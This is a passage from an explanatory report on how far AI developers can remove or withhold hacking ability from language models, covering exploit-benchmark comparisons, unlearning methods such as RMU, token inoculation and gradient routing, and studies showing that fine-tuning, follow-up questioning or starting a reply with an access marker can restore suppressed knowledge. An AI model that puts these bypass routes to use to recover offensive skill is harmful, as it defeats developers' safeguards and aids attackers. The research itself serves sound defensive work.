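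The gap in completed exploits may also overstate the underlying difference in skill. If a Firefox exploit took five equally hard steps, the success rates of 8.8%, 52.4% and 88.4% would imply that Opus 4.8 gets each step right about 62% of the time, Opus 5 88% and Mythos 5 98%. Opus 5 would then be ten percentage points behind Mythos 5 on each step and 26 ahead of Opus 4.8. The more detailed scores on ExploitBench also suggest a smaller gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. When Anthropic told both models to keep trying, Opus 5 reached an average of 10.14 out of 16 capabilities and Mythos 5 reached 10.80. Without that instruction, they reached 9.62 and 10.44, so the instruction raised Opus 5's score by almost as much as the gap between the models.

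Stronger elicitation might narrow the gap further. Anthropic used ExploitBench's standard software and no special tools to raise scores, and it doesn't report fine-tuning Opus 5 on attacks to see how much it would improve. If a little fine-tuning were enough for Opus 5 to match Mythos 5, most of the skill would have remained despite the omission of security material from later training.

On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 real vulnerabilities, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per exploit. Each model judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so a stricter judge might change the comparison.

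The results on network attacks conflict. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Opus 5 on three ranges and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. Its best attempt at Doing Life reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any model had reached by July, but the checkpoint averaged fewer steps than both Mythos models. It averaged more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

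On CyScenarioBench, by contrast, Opus 5 scores 13 percentage points below Mythos 5, but the benchmark has only nine challenges, so the gap amounts to little more than one challenge. Unlike AISI's ranges, the benchmark also includes monitoring that reacts to the attacker, so Mythos 5 may be better at avoiding detection or recovering from it. Other companies' scores can't help explain the gap because each lab's CyScenarioBench results come from different tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

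### Did Mythos 5 practise attacks?

If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on attacks but didn't train Opus 5 on them, the gap between the two models roughly measures what such training adds. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have said whether it trained Mythos 5 on attacks. It describes Mythos 5's training in the same general terms as Mythos Preview's and doesn't mention security tasks. The description of Mythos 5.1 is almost identical.

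Anthropic denied deliberate cyber training for Opus 5 but said nothing either way about Mythos 5. That silence is at most weak evidence that Mythos 5 had such training, because Anthropic had earlier denied explicit training for Mythos Preview and may not have thought the statement worth repeating. Mythos Preview reached 69% of the possible capabilities on ExploitBench, and Mythos 5 reached 78%. If Mythos Preview got that far without security practice, Mythos 5 could have gained the additional nine points the same way.

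If neither model practised attacks, Opus 5 must be worse at exploits for some other reason. Size is the obvious candidate, since Mythos Preview was larger than the Opus models. Opus 5 keeps up with Mythos 5 at ordinary programming, but a larger model can be much better at exploits without being much better at ordinary programming. Xiaomi's two MiMo models, described earlier, had similar coding scores, and the larger one was much better at exploits. Writing exploits may depend more on whatever large models are good at, such as keeping track of many details of a program's memory at once.

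The models could also differ in their pretraining data or in how long each was trained on other tasks. Opus 5's training data included text written by other models, and Anthropic doesn't say which ones. If a Mythos model, which is better at hacking, wrote some of that text, Opus 5 might have learned useful habits from it even without training on any security tasks.

Anthropic could largely resolve this by publishing whether Mythos 5's reinforcement learning included security tasks, and roughly how many. Comparing Opus 5 with an otherwise identical model trained with those tasks added would be even better. Moonshot has shown that a company can run this kind of comparison on a model of nearly three trillion parameters.

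### Exploit skill grew anyway

Without deliberate training on security tasks, Opus 5 wrote six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 and had 99 successful runs on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 also had no such training, general training alone produced these gains, and if it had some, the gains are even more striking because Opus 5 made them without that help.

The sixfold rise on Firefox may overstate how much the skill broadened. Models can choose which crash to work on in that test, and nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs. Opus 5 might have raised its score across many trials by learning to exploit one or two bugs reliably. ExploitBench is better evidence because each run is assigned one of 41 bugs. Opus 5 averaged 10.14 capabilities there, up from 5.56 for Opus 4.8, and mastering two bugs could not produce that average.

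General training doesn't raise exploit skill equally in every model. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 5, never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly tested model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Opus 5's score of 33.7% suggests that some of those models weren't capable enough yet, but a developer who saw only their results might have attributed the failures to leaving out security practice.

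Leaving out security training seems at best to delay exploit skill. Opus 5, which had no deliberate security training, reached 70% of the possible capabilities on ExploitBench in July 2026. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about three and a half months earlier, in April, and withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, reached 69%. By September, Mythos 5.1 was far ahead again, with 222 full exploits to Opus 5's 99. A developer that leaves out security training may therefore trail the best hacking models for some time, even as its own models become more dangerous each year.

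Moonshot's filter had a smaller measured effect than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but the two results don't conflict. Leaving out security training has a larger effect when a developer would otherwise have trained the model intensively on exploits. Moonshot removed security material from a broad mix, and perhaps little of that material taught exploit writing. The difference could also come from the tests, or from other differences between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

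A model that finds flaws better than it exploits them is still useful to defenders, who mostly need to find and repair bugs. Anthropic lets all Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to need it. It also gave Opus 5 classifiers much like those on Fable 5, since the model was stronger than Opus 4.8 and in some cases approached Mythos 5. Anthropic evidently didn't consider the missing training enough of a safeguard. Moonshot can't add classifiers to copies of Kimi that other people run, so it has to rely more on the missing training.

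## Erasing or isolating the knowledge inside the model

Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model to try to remove particular knowledge, whereas a developer has to decide to leave material out of the training data before training starts. Unlearning takes far less compute than training again, and a developer can do it as a last step before release. It usually uses two collections of text: a forget set, which contains the material the model should lose, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before.

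### Scrambling the model's activations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it, and later researchers still compare their own methods with this one. It is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and it works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for a token and passes to the next layer. RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text so far from their normal values that later layers can't make sense of them. Its first part is the forget loss, which training tries to make small:

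$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a passage from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, and $t$ is one of its $n_x$ tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ denotes the activations that the model being trained computes for that token at one chosen layer. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and points in a random direction that the researchers pick once and keep fixed. The number $c$ sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages.

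The second part holds everything else in place. It compares the activations with those of the original model, $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$, on passages from the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

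The weight $\alpha$ sets how much retaining counts relative to forgetting. In a toy layer with two activations, if $\mathbf{u}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ = 10, the target is (6, 8). A forget-set token with activations (1, 2) adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the loss, and training moves its activations towards the target. A retain-set token whose activations drift from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) adds 0.01 times $\alpha$, which is 1 if $\alpha$ is 100. In practice, RMU changes only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it.

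An earlier version of RMU pushed activations in a direction meant to make the model resemble a novice. Li and colleagues found that random directions worked just as well if the push was equally large. The method therefore seems to work by making the activations too big for later layers to use, without picking out anything specific to hacking. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for this and argues for changes that target particular features.

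On the open model Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the score on the cybersecurity test from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge without changing the weights. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers off the model's activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automatic search for a jailbreak on one question about a Safari exploit. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B model, but after RMU the model still produced gibberish at 2,500 steps. Fine-tuning on the forget set did restore the test score, as the next section discusses.

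### What WMDP-Cyber measures

The cybersecurity part of the WMDP test, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 questions with four options each. Li and colleagues organised them by the stages of an attack and put most of them in the stage where an attacker finds a flaw and builds an exploit:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 |
| Reconnaissance | 20 |
| Finding flaws: reading machine instructions | 283 |
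| Finding flaws: reading functions in source code | 300 |
| Finding flaws: reading network packets | 298 |
| Finding flaws and building exploits: other | 361 |
| Exploitation, such as using standard attack tools | 272 |
| Keeping control after a break-in | 182 |

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* describes WMDP as a test of factual knowledge. That slightly understates what WMDP-Cyber tests, since over 40% of its questions involve reading code, machine instructions or packets. But the model never runs a program, sees a crash or tries again. In the standard setup it doesn't reason in writing either, because the testers take whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most likely as its next token.

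WMDP-Cyber therefore covers little of what separated strong and weak models in the exploit tests described earlier, such as building primitives and getting past a sandbox. A model could fail the quiz because it no longer recognises the name of an attack tool, and still work out from a debugger how to use a memory error. Li and colleagues accept that a high-scoring model may be unable to use its knowledge, but they expect a low-scoring model to lack the knowledge an attacker needs. That expectation is weaker for hacking because, as with filtering, a coding agent can get many missing facts by experiment.

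Li and colleagues checked whether forgetting carries over to more dangerous questions, but only in biology. They had kept 122 especially sensitive questions out of the published test, and scores on those fell along with the rest. The equivalent check for hacking would be to have the model attempt real exploits before and after unlearning. This would only work with a model that could already write exploits, and the ones in this experiment were probably too weak.

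### How low the score should go

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reviewed a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged 20 harmless. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks which program compresses files. Ideal unlearning would leave a model able to answer these, so its score should stay above the 25% expected from guessing.

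Easley and Farquhar worked out how far above. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58%. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 108 dangerous questions and left it at 58% on the 20 harmless ones, it would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%$$

The harmless questions tend to be easy, so the model probably knew the answers to more than 58% of them. If it knew all of them, the ideal score would be 37%. Because the sample is small, the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%, which would put the upper figure of 37% between 33% and 42%.

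For Zephyr-7B, which started at 44.0%, the same calculation gives an ideal score of about 28.0%. RMU's 28.2% looks almost perfect by this standard. But if Zephyr originally knew most of the harmless answers, its score should have stayed a few points higher, so RMU probably erased some of those answers too. A developer who kept pushing the score towards 25% would make it look better by removing ordinary knowledge of computers.

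Easley and Farquhar's own method, LIRA, changes how the model represents a question instead of scrambling that representation. A classifier learns to tell from the model's internal representation whether a question belongs to the subject the model should forget. Training then adjusts the model's middle layers to make those questions harder for the classifier to recognise. The researchers retrain the classifier and repeat the process several times. LIRA lowered Gemma's score from 58% to 37%, a slightly smaller drop than RMU's 24 points.

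Neither method made Gemma noticeably worse at predicting the answers to general computing questions. But LIRA reduced Gemma's ability to predict the answers to hacking questions much more than RMU did, and RMU's output on those questions often contained nonsense. LIRA may only stop the model from expressing the dangerous knowledge. Easley and Farquhar don't guarantee that it removes the knowledge, and they say it won't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

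### Damage that a general-knowledge test misses

A one-point drop on MMLU sounds like a small price, but it can conceal a large loss in one subject. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and 100 of them are about computer security. A drop of 20 points on those 100 would lower the overall score by 0.14 points. Li and colleagues report the scores for individual subjects, and the losses are concentrated close to what they meant to erase:

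| Model | WMDP-Cyber | All of MMLU | MMLU computer security | MMLU college computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 65 → 45 | 50 → 49 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 84 → 46 | 63 → 57 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 80 → 58 | 64 → 67 |

Selectivity depends heavily on which general test is used. Zephyr lost 83% of its above-chance score on WMDP-Cyber, 3% on all of MMLU and 50% on computer security. Its selectivity is therefore about 28 against all of MMLU, but 1.7 against computer security. For the other two models, the figures are about 20 and 31 against all of MMLU, and 1.3 and 2.0 against computer security.

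The truth is probably somewhere in between. Some of the MMLU security questions concern attacks, so part of the loss there may be what a developer wants. With only 100 questions, each score could easily be off by five points or more, but all three models fell by at least 20. Li and colleagues themselves say that RMU erases too much, including introductory security knowledge that they had hoped to keep. (They removed biology and hacking knowledge from the same models, so some of the loss on MMLU comes from the biology.)

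Scores on college computer science fell less, which is weak evidence that the model can still program. But this test is also multiple-choice, and a model can know how a sorting algorithm works and still be unable to find a memory error in a large project. None of the tests in the table involves writing or repairing a program.

There is reason to expect some damage to programming skill. Li and colleagues built the forget set by searching GitHub for phrases such as "fuzzing", "dynamic analysis", "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing", then having a language model keep only the passages that taught offensive techniques in detail. These techniques still overlap with ordinary work. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until it crashes, is a standard way to test software, and network engineers capture traffic to find faults.

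The retain set did not directly protect that work. Li and colleagues had collected passages on operating systems, databases and systems programming to do so, but used Wikipedia articles instead. RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets were very different, because training on text close to the forget set tended to bring the unwanted knowledge back. They did check that activations on the unused computing passages stayed close to the original model's. Still, the text most relevant to preserve also interfered most with forgetting, which is a bad sign for separation.

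Follow-up questions can also reveal knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested models that had unlearned biology. When a model answered wrongly, they told it so and asked again without that option. A model that guesses both times gets 25% right at first and a third of the remaining 75% on the second try, or 50% in total. Models treated with two older methods mostly scored about 70% or more, so they still knew a good deal. With RMU, Llama-3-8B scored 54% and Zephyr-7B scored 56%, close to the score from guessing.

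RMU had side effects, however. When Pan and Wang told the models that they were wrong but left all the options available, the original Llama changed its answer almost every time, while the RMU version did so in only 18% of cases. Reading material from the forget set could also make an RMU model's later output considerably worse, which a quiz of separate questions would not reveal. That could be a serious problem for a coding agent, which might open a file about fuzzing during an ordinary job and then be unable to continue.

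### Redirecting activations while the model runs

Some newer methods try to avoid this damage by leaving the weights alone. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, sort the forget set into clusters of similar documents and record the model's average activations for each one. When a user sends a request, a small separate model compares it with the clusters. If nothing is similar enough, the main model runs as usual. Otherwise, the method turns the activations away from the forgotten subject:

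$$\mathbf{h}' = (\mathbf{h} - \beta\mathbf{v})\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h} - \beta\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ holds the activations at one layer and $\mathbf{h}'$ holds their new values. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ points towards the matching clusters, after the researchers remove the part it shares with the retain set, and $\beta$ sets how much of it is subtracted. The fraction at the end restores the original length, so the method changes only the direction of the activations, whereas RMU inflates their size. With $\mathbf{h}$ = (3, 4), $\mathbf{v}$ = (0, 5) and $\beta$ = 0.2, the subtraction gives (3, 3), and restoring the length of 5 gives about (3.5, 3.5).

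Turani and colleagues tested the method mainly on models that had memorised facts about invented authors. The comparison with the clusters was essential. When they applied a single redirection to every request, the usefulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model fell to zero. When they kept the comparison but replaced the redirection with an instruction to refuse, the model still assigned a high probability to the forgotten answers, so redirection does more than an instruction to refuse. They report that the method also works on WMDP without breaking the model.

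As a way to separate hacking skill, this method has the same limitation as a classifier. Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content stays in the model's parameters, and they intend the method for companies that keep their weights private. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the method. The comparison also depends on the subject of the request. A person can ask a coding agent to investigate a crash without mentioning security, and the agent may not encounter anything that looks like hacking until many steps later.

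### Marking hazardous knowledge

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that developers should keep dual-use knowledge in the model and control access to it. Their method, token inoculation, inserts a special marker before hazardous sentences during a further round of text prediction, so the model learns to associate the marker with that subject. In fine-tuning, the model learns to answer hazardous questions when its reply begins with the marker and to refuse them otherwise. The company can then add the marker only for approved customers.

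The first step is to identify the hazardous sentences. For hacking, Lee and colleagues collected sentences about hands-on offensive work and sentences about concepts or defence, and converted both into vectors. They used the difference between the two groups' average vectors as a direction, and marked every forget-set sentence that lay far enough along it, about 35% of the total.

For biology, general Wikipedia articles were enough to keep the model from refusing too much. For hacking, harmless text is so similar to the hazardous kind that the researchers had to add 4,173 security documents without markers, compared with only 849 marked ones. They also added nearly 3,000 harmless security questions to the fine-tuning. RMU had worked worse when its retain set was close to the hazardous material, but this is less of a problem for token inoculation because it doesn't try to make the model forget.

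On Qwen2.5-14B, the score on WMDP-Cyber fell from 49.5% to 10.9%, and the score on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 83.0% to 69.0%. The WMDP-Cyber score is now well below the 25% expected from guessing, which shows that the model was refusing to answer and not merely lacking the knowledge. The earlier selectivity formula doesn't work here because it would give a loss of 158%. The loss in ordinary security knowledge is easier to interpret, at 14 of the 58 points above chance, or 24%, though some of this may also be refusals.

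The biology version shows that the knowledge survives intact. Qwen2.5-14B originally scored 79.2% on the biology part of WMDP. After token inoculation, it scored about 10% without the marker and 80.4% with it. The marker works only at the start of the model's reply, so a user who typed it into a question got a refusal 89% of the time. Someone running a copy of the weights can start the reply with the marker. Lee and colleagues recommend combining the marker with other access controls, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence.

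Their keyword list shows how hard it is to separate hacking from ordinary programming. The terms they used to find "practical" offensive sentences include names of processor registers, the debugger gdb, and standard C functions for copying and allocating memory. These terms appear in exploit write-ups, but programmers who fix crashes in C also use them every day. The security experiment used multiple-choice questions to measure ordinary skill, so it doesn't show whether the model became more reluctant or less able to debug C programs.

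Lee and colleagues' biology results give another reason to distrust quiz scores. The team asked models 142 especially hazardous questions without answer options. After RMU, Qwen2.5-14B answered only 9.9% of them correctly, but at least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 38.7% of its responses, compared with 88.7% for the original model. A wrong answer can still contain something useful to an attacker, and in hacking the attacker can quickly test which parts work.

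### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A developer who controls training from the start can try to gather hacking knowledge in one place and then delete it. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues describe how to control which part of a model learns from which data. Normally, every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the changes by a mask that depends on the example. In simplified form, one step is

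$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla \ell(x)$$

where $\theta$ and $\eta$ are the weights and the step size, as before, and $\nabla \ell(x)$ is the gradient of the prediction error on example $x$. The mask $m(x)$ has one entry per weight, usually 0 or 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a model has four weights and the developer reserves the last one for exploits. An exploit write-up might have the gradient (3, −1, 2, 4). With the mask (0, 0, 0, 1), this becomes (0, 0, 0, 4), so the write-up changes only the reserved weight. After training, the developer sets that weight to zero.

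The mask affects only learning. The model still uses all its weights to predict each token of the write-up, so the reserved part can build on what the rest of the model has learned about programming. One training run also gives the developer two models, a complete one for approved defenders and one without the reserved part for everyone else. With filtering, the developer would have to train each model separately.

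Routing may also handle labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses an exploit write-up, the whole model learns from it. With routing, the reserved part may already predict such text well when an unlabelled write-up appears, so the remaining weights have less to learn from it. Shilov and colleagues extended this idea in December 2025 with selective gradient masking, which also restricts the chosen material to dedicated parameters. They tried using it to remove one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and it handled labelling errors better than filtering did.

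Neither a language nor biology is much like hacking. Roland and colleagues studied something closer to it when they confined specialist subjects, including computer security, to removable parts of a model. But like their filtering experiment, described earlier, this one used academic papers and tested only text prediction.

Exploit skill may be hard to confine, just as it is hard to filter out, because the general part of the model would still learn much of it from text that no one would label as hacking. Deleting the reserved part might remove specialised tricks for escaping a sandbox, but the model would keep its ability to study a crash and test ideas about it. If the general part had come to rely on the reserved part for ordinary work with memory, the deletion would also make the model worse at programming. To find out, researchers would have to route exploit write-ups and attack code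 to the reserved part of a model large enough to write exploits, then test the model on both exploitation and hard debugging before and after deleting that part.

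## Whether further training brings the skill back

A model that fails a hacking test after unlearning may have lost the skill, or it may only have stopped showing it. The difference matters most for models with published weights, which anyone can train further.

### Three explanations for a low score

When a model fails a hacking test, the ability may be absent, so that nothing in the weights beyond general skill would help the model write an exploit. It may be suppressed, so that the weights still hold the ability but a later change stops the model from using it. Refusal training does this, and so does RMU when it scrambles a model's activations. Or the test may have missed an ability the model could have used all along, because the prompt was confusing, the tools didn't suit the model or the testers gave it too few attempts.

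A quiz score doesn't distinguish these cases. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, notes that researchers who unlearn by changing a model's weights usually treat answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence of what knowledge remains. Pan and Wang found that Llama models that had unlearned biology scored higher on a biology question after a conversation about an unrelated subject than when it was asked on its own. The unlearning had suppressed some of the knowledge, but asking one question at a time made the suppression look stronger than it was.

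### Recovery cost

Further training can help tell the three cases apart. A tester trains the model on batches of hacking examples, tests it after each batch, and plots its score against the number of examples or the amount of computing used. The tester then does the same with a comparison model that has equal general skill but never had hacking skill.

The recovery cost is the smallest amount of training after which the score reaches a chosen target $s$. If $n_{\text{treated}}(s)$ is that amount for the treated model and $n_{\text{new}}(s)$ is the amount for the comparison model, then

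$$\text{relative recovery cost} = \frac{n_{\text{treated}}(s)}{n_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

The table gives made-up scores on a set of exploit tasks for the comparison model and three treated models. All four start at 5%.

| Training examples | Never had the skill | Skill removed | Skill suppressed | Skill missed by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 24% | 60% | 61% |
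| 10,000 | 60% | 60% | 62% | 62% |

Suppose the target is 60%. The model that lost the skill needs 10,000 examples to reach it, as many as the comparison model, so the ratio of the two is 1. The model with the suppressed skill needs 1,000, a ratio of 0.1. The last model needs ten, a ratio of 0.001. Ten examples are too few to teach exploit writing, so they probably just show the model what kind of answer the test required.

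Weak suppression could produce much the same recovery curve as a bad test, so testers should also try better prompts and tools without any further training. If those alone restore the score, the model could already use the skill. It is harder to interpret a result where recovery takes many training examples, because a more skilled attacker might choose better examples or training settings and need far fewer.

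### Facts that unlearning only hid

Many experiments report how quickly a score returns but have no comparison model. Deeb and Roger (2024) explain in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that if the knowledge returns after a certain number of training steps, nobody can say whether the model recovered it or learned it afresh. Some methods also deliberately make fine-tuning slower, which delays recovery without removing any knowledge.

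Their solution was to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. They used facts that don't help with one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After a model had unlearned all of them, they retrained it on 628 and tested it on another 157. Learning the first group couldn't teach the second, so any improvement on the second group had to come from knowledge still in the weights. They then compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

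$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out score of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out score of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate of at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested, including RMU. They also retrained the Zephyr model that RMU's inventors had released and recovered most of its lost score. The inventors' classifiers had found almost no trace of the answers in that kind of model's activations. Deeb and Roger explain that such classifiers can't detect knowledge that remains in the weights without showing up in the activations.

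The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes correct guesses. In a hypothetical case where the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an unlearned model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or 79% of the original's score above chance, which is still most of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger also turned RMU up until the model's score on material it was meant to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge, so the methods' failure wasn't due to trying to protect other abilities.

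Facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to erase. When the researchers taught a model randomly generated birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was under 35% for two of the three methods. They warn that tests built on such facts can make unlearning look more durable than it would be for pretrained knowledge. Many tests published since use TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, which models also learn about through fine-tuning.

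However, this method doesn't suit hacking very well. Deeb and Roger say that it can't test whether a model has unlearned a skill such as coding, and they removed skill-based questions from the WMDP test before using it. If someone trains a model on 600 exploits and it gets better at 150 others, it may have recovered a lost skill or learned techniques that the two groups share. Determining which happened would again require a comparison model that never had the skill.

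### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether the problem lies in how unlearning trains a model. They took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate one that had never learned it. The first model learned to answer just as the second would, which is about the best result that training on outputs could achieve, but a few steps of fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back. Two models can evidently give the same answers even though one has much more knowledge stored in its weights.

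The researchers then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate an unlearned one. The new model picked up the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted abilities, and the removal was more durable. Because the new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, knowledge that never affects those outputs cannot reach it. Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also developed a method that adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then trains the copy to imitate the original. This method also made unlearning more durable on WMDP.

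This could help with facts about particular vulnerabilities or attack tools, but probably less with the skills hacking shares with debugging. A company would want the new model to copy everything the old one does when it investigates a crash, and copying those outputs would also teach it much of what an attacker does.

### Relearning tests in 2026

Most tests published in 2026 found that unlearned knowledge, including knowledge of hacking, is easy to restore. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), attacks that changed the weights of unlearned models often brought their scores close to the original model's. A small number of samples from the forget set, or related to it, was enough to restore the knowledge fully. Attacks aimed at biology could also bring back knowledge of hacking. The paper suggests that automatic searches for jailbreaks do so badly against RMU, as in the Safari example described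 earlier, because scrambled activations give the search no useful signal about which changes to the prompt would help. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also found retraining much more effective than attacks through prompts.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned the WMDP material. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the RMU version regained 27 percentage points and a newer variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions recovered little, but they had lost much of their general ability. A model this damaged will be slow to respond to retraining, and a developer who tested only the forgotten subject might mistake this for durable unlearning.

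Methods that aim for durability have had mixed results:

- *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on 100 biology questions for 100 steps. The score reached 58.4% with the paper's own method and 64.5% with an older one. The paper describes 58.4% as substantially suppressed, but guessing gives 25%, and the new method held back only about 15% of the older method's score above that level.
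- *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and a strong rival both suffered after one pass of retraining on the forget set. The test was TOFU, which should have been an easy case.
- *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) comes closest to the comparison that recovery cost requires, because it includes a model that never trained on the forget set. The researchers retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of what it had forgotten, then measured how easily the start of an answer brought out the rest. Their method adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. It made recovery harder with every kind of unlearning they tried, and the best version stayed close to the comparison model throughout.

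The last result suggests that some material can perhaps be removed. But the retraining was light, and the test measured whether a model could reproduce particular answers. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with exploits.

### Why harmless material can restore what was suppressed

An attacker may not need any hacking examples to restore the skill. Unlearning methods tend to make a broad change that disrupts many facts at once, because suppressing a subject fact by fact would be laborious. RMU does this by pushing the activations for all the forget-set text in one direction. Undoing the change for some of that text can undo it for the rest.

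Suppose a model uses one internal signal both to follow ordinary debugging problems and to recall exploit techniques. (A real model would spread the signal over many weights, and the numbers here are invented.) Unlearning reduces the signal from 10 to 2, which makes the model forget exploits and get worse at debugging. Fine-tuning on harmless debugging tasks then raises the signal to 9, because a stronger signal improves debugging. Most of the exploit knowledge becomes usable again, although the training data contained no exploits. Raising the signal would not have restored that knowledge if unlearning had removed it.

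Experiments have produced conflicting results on how closely the training material must be related to the forgotten material. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier studies in which training on data that had little in common with the forget set reversed unlearning. As described earlier, training on Wikipedia articles also undid one safeguard against biology knowledge. But in *Beyond Forgetting*, samples unrelated to the forget set did not restore the knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that training on indirect substitutes restored far less than training on the forgotten examples themselves, though it used the TOFU dataset, where facts about one invented author have little to do with anything else.

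Hacking is much more closely related to harmless knowledge and skills than facts about invented authors are. RMU clearly damaged ordinary knowledge of computer security, so fine-tuning to repair that damage might well also restore some offensive knowledge. A company might then restore the skill by accident while adapting a downloaded model to its own code. A direct test would be to fine-tune an unlearned model on debugging tasks alone and then have it attempt exploits, but no one seems to have published one.

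### OpenAI's attempt to turn gpt-oss into a hacker

These experiments all start with a skill that someone tried to remove. OpenAI instead studied how much hacking skill an attacker could add to a general model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as they could make it before OpenAI released the weights in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, OpenAI's own RL methods and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

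The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 CTFs that were written for high-school or university students or had no stated level. It could use a command line with security tools and search the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept professional-level CTFs and five simulated networks for the final test.

The training raised the score on professional CTFs only slightly, within the margin of error. The trained model still scored below o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of a few months earlier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a gap of 3 percentage points when a model gets twelve attempts at each challenge. None of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

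The researchers also tried fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger model, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither raised the score by more than four percentage points. They then estimated how far repeated attempts could take it, using a version of the formula for several attempts given earlier:

$$\text{chance of success within } k \text{ attempts} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

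Here $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for a model's tendency to fail in the same way each time. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would equal only ten independent ones. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional CTFs. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code offline, but an attacker on a live network would risk discovery.

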